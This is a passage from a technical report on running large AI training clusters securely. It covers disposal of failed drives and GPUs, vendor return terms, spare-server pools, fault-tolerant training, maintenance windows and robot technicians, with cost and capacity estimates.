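FedRAMP requires a designated person to approve the removal of a GPU or any other component for off-site repair. Operators must first wipe the information they specify from the component, and drives need the most care.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced NIST's 2014 guidance on erasing storage. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the three methods. Clearing overwrites the storage a user can reach, which stops casual recovery. Purging uses stronger techniques that should prevent recovery even in a laboratory. Destroying means shredding or burning the device.

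The new version of the NIST guidance (NIST, 2025) no longer explains most techniques for erasing data. Instead, it refers operators to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or a standard that their organisation has approved. It still explains cryptographic erase, in which the operator destroys the key to an encrypted drive so that nobody can read the data left on it. NIST also added advice on whether to trust a manufacturer's erase function. An assessor who hears that a site follows the NIST guidance should therefore ask which standard it uses and who has checked that the erase commands work.

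A failed drive that no longer responds can't carry out a command to erase itself. Cryptographic erase may still work if the only copy of the key is stored elsewhere, but the operator has to be sure that the drive never held unencrypted data. Destroying the drive is simpler, and even at an assumed $1,000 each, replacing the roughly 1,900 drives that fail each year in the central case would cost less than $2 million.

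### Keeping failed GPUs

Destroying GPUs costs far more. If every GPU and HBM interruption in Meta's table led to a replacement, technicians would remove about 36 GPUs a day from the reference cluster, or 13,200 a year. At $30,000 each, giving up the warranty exchange on all of them would cost almost $400 million a year, about a sixth of the cluster's yearly GPU cost. Many HBM faults need no replacement, so the real figure should be lower.

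Manufacturers normally want the failed part back. NVIDIA requires customers to ship old equipment within 10 days of an advance replacement's arrival. At 36 failed GPUs a day, up to 360 could be waiting in the storeroom. NVIDIA also sells services that let customers keep parts which may hold sensitive data. One covers only solid-state drives in DGX systems, and another covers DGX systems and network switches.

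Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) shows how restrictive such terms can be. Each contract covers one server and allows one repair during its term. Once a customer has kept 5% of the GPUs it has under contract, it must return any further defective ones. Dell can also cancel the service if a customer's replacements greatly exceed the normal failure rate.

For a reference cluster built entirely from covered Dell servers, the 5% limit is 20,000 GPUs. At 13,200 failures a year, the operator would reach it in about 18 months, or in about 10 weeks if each repair replaced a whole board of eight GPUs. The one-repair rule is also a poor fit for servers that fail repeatedly. Dell's terms exclude wiping, and Dell has no duty to remove data from parts that customers return.

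HBM loses the weights when the power goes off, so this matters less than it first appears. Returning a GPU is probably acceptable at most sites if the operator confirms that the power was off, removes the chip's identity from its list of trusted devices and records the serial number. An SL5 site has more reason to keep everything, since a failed board still contains firmware and a cryptographic key that a state laboratory could study. It should negotiate these terms before buying the servers.

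The next table gives a reasonable default for each kind of part. These defaults are judgements, and an operator's encryption or contracts may justify different ones.

| Removed part | What it may still hold | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Checkpoint pieces, code, passwords | Destroy on site |
| GPU board | Firmware, identity key | Return after revoking its identity; keep at SL5 |
| Memory module | Nothing, once the power has been off for a few minutes | Return |
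| Motherboard with management controller | Firmware, network settings, passwords | Wipe and confirm, or destroy |
| Network switch | Settings, keys, logs | Wipe and confirm, or destroy |
| Transceiver or cable | Very little | Return or recycle after inspection |

Packaging also needs checking, because someone could easily carry out a drive in a carton with a returned GPU, and the paperwork would look normal. NIST has a control for searching people and equipment at the exit, but no FedRAMP level requires it. RAND's baseline controls for retired hardware cover secure storage, chain of custody and destruction.

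The simplest way to test these controls is to count the drives at the end of each shift. The number of new drives fitted should equal the number of old ones in the locked bin, and the serial numbers should match the tickets. At five drives a day, the check takes minutes and would reveal a missing drive the same day, before a disposal firm could issue a certificate for it.

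## Reducing the number of visits

Each avoided visit means one less door check, one less ticket to match and about three hours less staff time. Few of the methods available to operators eliminate visits, and most only delay repairs. Delaying repairs still helps security, because an operator that decides when people come in can keep its halls empty the rest of the time.

### Spare servers

*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes three kinds of spare servers a cluster might keep. A job that needs 4,096 servers might start with 16 more, called warm standbys, which can take over without the job going back to the scheduler. Other spares sit idle but powered on until a job needs them. Spares of the third kind, used last, run other work that the operator has to interrupt first. If all three kinds run out, the job stalls until a repair finishes.

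*AIReSim* uses a simulator to test which settings affect the length of a training run. Whether a manual repair took one, two or three days made no significant difference, but the time needed to restart the job and to free a server from other work mattered. The paper concludes that 32 extra servers are enough for the 4,096-server job, but it recommends a pool of 4,160, which is 64 extra. These spares are only 0.8% to 1.6% of the job.

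The paper describes its settings as hypothetical. It assumes at least 10 failures per 1,000 servers per day, several times Meta's published rates, so a settled cluster may need fewer spares.

For the reference cluster, Little's law gives the number of broken servers:

servers out of service = repairs per day × days per repair

*Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median repair in Microsoft's cloud takes three days. With the central case's 69 repairs a day, that would put about 207 servers (0.4%) out of service. Some repairs take far longer, often because a part isn't available, and the slowest 1% take 190 days or more. At any moment, 2% of Microsoft's servers are waiting for repair, which would be 1,000 servers in the reference cluster. These figures are for ordinary cloud servers, but the wait for parts could easily be as long for GPUs.

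On the earlier assumptions, a server's GPUs cost $48,000 a year, so 207 spares would cost about $10 million a year, slightly more than the extra wages for the two-person rule. Faster diagnosis reduces this cost. Wen and colleagues' software cut repair time by about a sixth, and they list lower spending on spares among its benefits.

Spares don't reduce visits by themselves, but they give software time to try a repair first. In *AIReSim*, a failed server goes through automated testing and repair for about two hours, and only the remaining cases wait for a technician. The simulation assumes that 40% of automated repairs and 20% of manual ones leave the fault in place. These servers return to service and fail again, so an operator that relies on automated repair should count how often each server comes back for repair.

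The location of the spares also matters. Meta keeps each replica of a model within one building, so a replica may not be able to use a spare in another building. Each of the reference cluster's 17 buildings would need its own reserve.

### Fault-tolerant training

Spares shorten a stoppage, but the remaining servers still wait while the job restarts. Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this wait by restarting only the replica that contains the failed machine. When the repaired replica is ready, it copies the current weights from a healthy replica while the other replicas train the next step. It contributes nothing to that step, and afterwards all the replicas match again.

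They tested this once at full scale, with 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. After they shut down one replica on purpose, the other 11 resumed at full speed. Meta's figure of 80% useful time, up from 44%, is a calculation. It assumes a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, with 3 minutes of complete stall and 7 minutes on 11 of the 12 replicas:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

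The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%, so this is probably a misprint.

The three-minute figure also looks slightly optimistic. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The total of nearly five minutes would give 72%. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a bug and a power-control feature, so the total would be about three minutes only if both were fixed. They planned to repeat the test when 100,000 GPUs were free again.

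Even 72% is far better than 44%, though the gain is smaller if failures are rarer. At the better-supported rate of one failure every 50 minutes, useful time would rise from 80% to about 93%.

The method makes repairs less urgent but doesn't reduce their number. The reference cluster would still need 69 replacement servers a day, and without a replacement, one broken server would hold up the other 1,023 in its replica. Fault-tolerant training therefore depends on having enough spares. When it does, a repair doesn't hold up 100,000 GPUs, so the shift leader has much less reason to split a pair or skip a check.

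This kind of recovery might harm the model, because the amount of data in each step varies as replicas drop out and rejoin. Salpekar and colleagues found no lasting loss of quality, but they tested on 256 GPUs with a much smaller model, since repeated full-scale runs are too expensive.

Kim and colleagues deal with failures that need no repair. Their system, Leto, keeps the weights and a half-prepared replacement program on the same server, so training can resume there after a crash. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based systems on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, more than 95% of the time was productive. Leto keeps spares available for servers that are broken, but it doesn't reduce the number of visits, because these failures didn't need one.

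### Service windows

Once repairs can wait, an operator can group them. In a service window, technicians enter a building at a fixed time and repair everything that has failed since the last window. A server that fails at a random moment waits, on average, half the time between windows. With a weekly window, that is 3.5 days, so about 240 servers would be out of service, or 0.5% of the fleet. With a daily window, about 35 servers would be out of service.

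These figures assume that the first visit fixes the fault. If it doesn't, the server fails its tests some hours later, when the technicians may have gone, and waits a full interval for the next attempt. The table shows how much this adds, assuming that tests finish before the next window and leaving out the time they take.

| Window | Servers out: 1 visit per repair | 1.5 visits | 2 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
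| Daily | 35 | 69 | 104 |
| Weekly | 242 | 483 | 725 |
| Weekly, with a second session the next day | 242 | 276 | 311 |
| Every 30 days | 1,035 | 2,070 | 3,105 |

At the central value of 1.5 visits, a weekly window takes twice as many servers out of service as the simple calculation suggests. A short second session the next day removes most of that increase, so operators should plan one from the start.

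Broken servers build up between windows, so the spares have to cover the peak rather than the average. With weekly windows, about 480 servers would be broken just before each one. Doing a week's work, about 725 visits, in one 12-hour day would take about 150 pairs of technicians. Giving each building its own day is much easier, with about 43 visits per building per week.

Maintenance windows make the alarms much more useful. If a building's window is on Monday, staff don't have to check for a ticket to know that a rack door opening on Thursday deserves attention. But an attacker can also learn the schedule, and several pairs of technicians work in the same hall at once, which gives a dishonest technician more cover.

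Weekly windows work poorly for racks with 72 GPUs. If one fault takes the whole rack out of use, the 276 repairs waiting under weekly windows would idle about 5% of the fleet's 5,556 racks, while daily windows would idle a little over 1%. An operator with these racks has to open its halls every day or keep the rest of a rack running after a fault.

### Leaving failed machines in place

The extreme version of a service window is to make no repairs and leave failed servers in place until technicians replace the whole rack. James Hamilton's *Architecture for Modular Data Centers* proposed this for servers in shipping containers. A container would slowly lose capacity as servers failed, but with 50 dead out of 1,000 it would still have 95% of its capacity.

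Without repairs, 5% of the servers in the reference cluster would be dead after about 37 days. If failures were spread evenly, 10% would be dead after 11 weeks and 40% after a year, with an average loss of 21% over that year. At $2.4 billion a year for GPUs, that loss would amount to about $500 million of idle hardware.

The real loss would probably be smaller, since some machines fail far more often than others and each can be lost only once. If 15% of servers fail at six times the rate of the rest, as in the default settings of Pattabiraman and colleagues, the loss after a year would be 34%, which is still far too much.

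Cost sets a stricter limit on the time between visits. After five days without repairs, about 0.7% of servers would be out, and that idle hardware costs as much per day as the whole 110-person repair team. By 37 days, the share of servers in service would also fall below 95%, a level that Maddukuri and Mehendale report Microsoft exceeds across a very large fleet. Going more than a week or so without repairs is therefore hard to justify on cost, although a high-security site might accept a longer gap during a sensitive run. Leaving a failed server alone is easier to justify in its last week, because a repair costs about as much in wages as five days of that server's GPUs.

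Microsoft's sealed underwater data centre, Natick, is the usual evidence that unattended servers can last. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), fewer than 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Failed servers stayed off until Microsoft recovered the capsule. Microsoft credits the nitrogen inside and the absence of people who bump into machines and pull cables, but the trial can't show how much each contributed.

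Natick's eightfold improvement implies that no more than about 4% of the comparable servers on land failed each year. The reference cluster needs about 50 hands-on repairs a year for every 100 servers, so Natick's success is weak evidence that the same design would work for GPU servers.

Switching off only the broken part wastes less than taking the whole server out of service. Hyrax, the Microsoft system that Lyu and colleagues describe, disables a faulty memory module, drive or fan and returns the server to use for smaller customers. It never disables more than two parts of one type. In simulations of 66 clusters over six years, Hyrax cut repairs by 50 to 60%. At the time of the paper, Microsoft had used it for a few months on a limited set of parts.

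AI training servers would benefit much less from Hyrax. It works because an ordinary server has dozens of memory modules and can run without one, while a training job normally uses all eight GPUs in a server. Of the 406 interruptions in Meta's table that can require physical repair, only 34 came from drives, main memory or cooling.

An operator could still move a server with seven working GPUs to lighter work, such as answering users' requests. If every fault disabled one GPU and the others stayed useful, the loss after a year would be about 6%. This estimate is optimistic because a PCIe or board fault can disable several GPUs at once. The move would also put a damaged server in the group that holds the largest share of a model's weights.

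Some visits come in large batches under any policy. Lyu and colleagues counted about a dozen cases in three years in which Microsoft had to replace a whole class of parts, and disabling parts would have solved only one of them. A site that plans for almost no visits still needs a way to bring in a large vetted team for a recall.

### Links and switches

Leaving failed links unrepaired makes far more sense. At the earlier estimate of 11 failures a day among 600,000 links between switches, only 0.7% would be dead after a year without repairs. In a network with parallel paths, such as the eight-port design, even a failed switch removes only part of a server's bandwidth.

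Leaving those links until someone has to service the switch anyway would save up to 23 visits a day, and leaving flapping links in service might save another 16. This would require some extra network capacity.

The main weakness of redundancy is that it hides faults. A bad batch of parts may cause dead links to cluster on one switch, and the operator notices only when the last path to a rack fails. Borrill points out that a network also takes time to detect a dead link, from microseconds in some hardware to hours in some routing systems. A PCIe connection inside a server can drop to its slowest speed, more than 12 times slower, without reporting an error. Operators therefore have to count dead and slow links continuously and set a threshold for sending in a technician.

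Better optical parts would prevent some of these failures. Co-packaged optics convert electrical signals to light beside the switch chip instead of in a plug-in transceiver. Semiconductor Engineering's *All AI Data Center Interconnects Will Be Optical Within 5 Years* reports that Meta presented data in 2026 showing that the version it tested was more reliable than plug-in modules. Technicians would have no transceiver to reseat, but when the optics fail, a technician may have to replace the whole switch, which also holds settings and keys.

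Software can often fix faults in the switches themselves. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* describes a Facebook system that tries to repair network devices automatically and calls a technician only if the repair fails.

### Robots

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB on swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* notes that the robots Meta already uses do much simpler jobs. Most of the press coverage of the programme in August and September 2026 was based on a report in WIRED.

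| Stage | What the robots do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Press power buttons, move racks | Meta |
| In use | Load backup tapes | Many data centres, for years |
| Tried in a working data centre | Patrol and inspect equipment | A robot with remote human control, 2023 |
| On trial | Handle network cables | Meta, Iowa |
| On trial | Reseat hardware | Meta, Ohio |
| Factory tests | Plug in connectors on server test trays | NVIDIA and Foxconn |
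| In development in 2023 | Replace failed drives | Alibaba |

None of these accounts describes a robot that opens a server and replaces a GPU board, which is what most hands-on repairs involve. The headline claim that robots could take over 80% of the work is one Meta worker's estimate for some technicians, not a company forecast, according to Techstrong.it. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* raises the prospect of sites with few or no people, but the trials are a long way from that.

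The visit estimate has a gap because its central case treats every reboot as remote. Meta wouldn't need a robot to press power buttons if remote restarts always worked. An operator should check how many of its "remote" fixes involve a walk to the rack.

NVIDIA and Foxconn have published some of the few success rates for robots that plug in cables. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* reports that their robots succeeded 90 to 95% of the time and took about 40 seconds a cable, against a target of 72 seconds for all four. If each connection succeeds or fails independently, all four go in on the first attempt only 66 to 81% of the time. The robots were working on a factory line, where they don't have to reach past a running server, and NVIDIA says the technology isn't ready for wide use. At those rates, a robot in a crowded rack might cause a fair number of the technician visits it was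 meant to prevent.

Robots would leave the harder repairs to people. Turyshev, writing about data centres in orbit, expects human technicians to be useful mainly for faults nobody planned for, such as bent connectors, leaks with no obvious source and broken robots. If the same is true on the ground, robots will eliminate the short visits but not the long ones, where an escort has the most trouble telling normal work from sabotage.

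Robots and the people who control them also need protection. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (Xie and Li, 2023) describes an inspection robot that a person can take over remotely through a virtual-reality headset. An attacker who broke into a similar system with arms could handle the hardware in a rack without passing a guard. The draft SL5 standard's ban on wireless devices would keep most mobile robots out of Red Zones, and RAND's ban on third parties would prevent a robot maker from logging in to fix its product.

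It seems sensible to control a robot's access much as one would a technician's. The robot should work only when a ticket authorizes it, and two people should approve any remote control session. A machine that can only pull one type of drive is much easier to secure than a general-purpose arm, because an attacker could make it do fewer things. Someone also has to repair the robot, which adds visits.

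### A combined example

Suppose technicians in the reference cluster initially respond to each fault as it happens. Each day they make 104 visits for servers, up to 23 for links between switches and 16 for flapping links, for a total of up to 143. If each visit takes 1.5 hours, every building has someone inside for about 68 hours a week. If each repair takes a server out of service for a day, 69 servers are out on average.

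The operator then makes three changes:

- It leaves dead and flapping links between switches alone until the switch needs other work, which removes 39 visits a day.
- It improves remote repair, so that software fixes one in six of the faults that used to need a technician. This is a guess, though less than the earlier calculation for PCIe faults implied. It leaves about 58 repairs and 86 visits a day.
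- It repairs servers only in windows, with five pairs working in a building at the same time. One visit in 20 is too urgent to wait.

The table compares daily windows with weekly ones that have a second session the next day. It includes half a day for the final tests. The spares are enough to cover each building just before its window, with a margin for bad weeks.

| | Immediate repair | Weekly windows | Daily windows |
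|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a day | 143 | 86 | 86 |
| Hours a week with people in each building | 68 | 21 | 21 |
| Servers out of service, on average | 69 (0.14%) | 260 (0.5%) | 86 (0.17%) |
| Spares needed | 140 (0.3%) | 570 (1.1%) | 160 (0.3%) |

Visits fall by 40%, and the time with people on the floor falls by about 70%. Most of the reduction in time comes from several pairs working at once, so it is the same for both kinds of window. The daily version loses almost no capacity.

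Weekly windows cost about $8 million a year more in idle GPUs than daily windows, or up to $20 million more if the extra spares never do other work. They keep each building closed five days out of seven, except for urgent repairs. The extra cost may be worth paying in the buildings that hold the most sensitive models, with daily windows everywhere else.

The team shrinks only slightly, from the 110 people needed to repair servers around the clock to about 100. Five pairs per window, across 17 buildings, takes about 90 people, and keeping one pair on call at all hours takes another ten. The remaining visits are easier to supervise, though, because technicians can make nearly all of them during the day.

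This plan depends on the central failure rate. In the high case of 512 server visits a day, each building would have about 30. Five pairs would need about 15 hours a day, seven days a week, to finish them, so the halls would again be occupied most of the time. The operator would then have to add pairs to each building, or find out why its servers fail so often before relying on windows.
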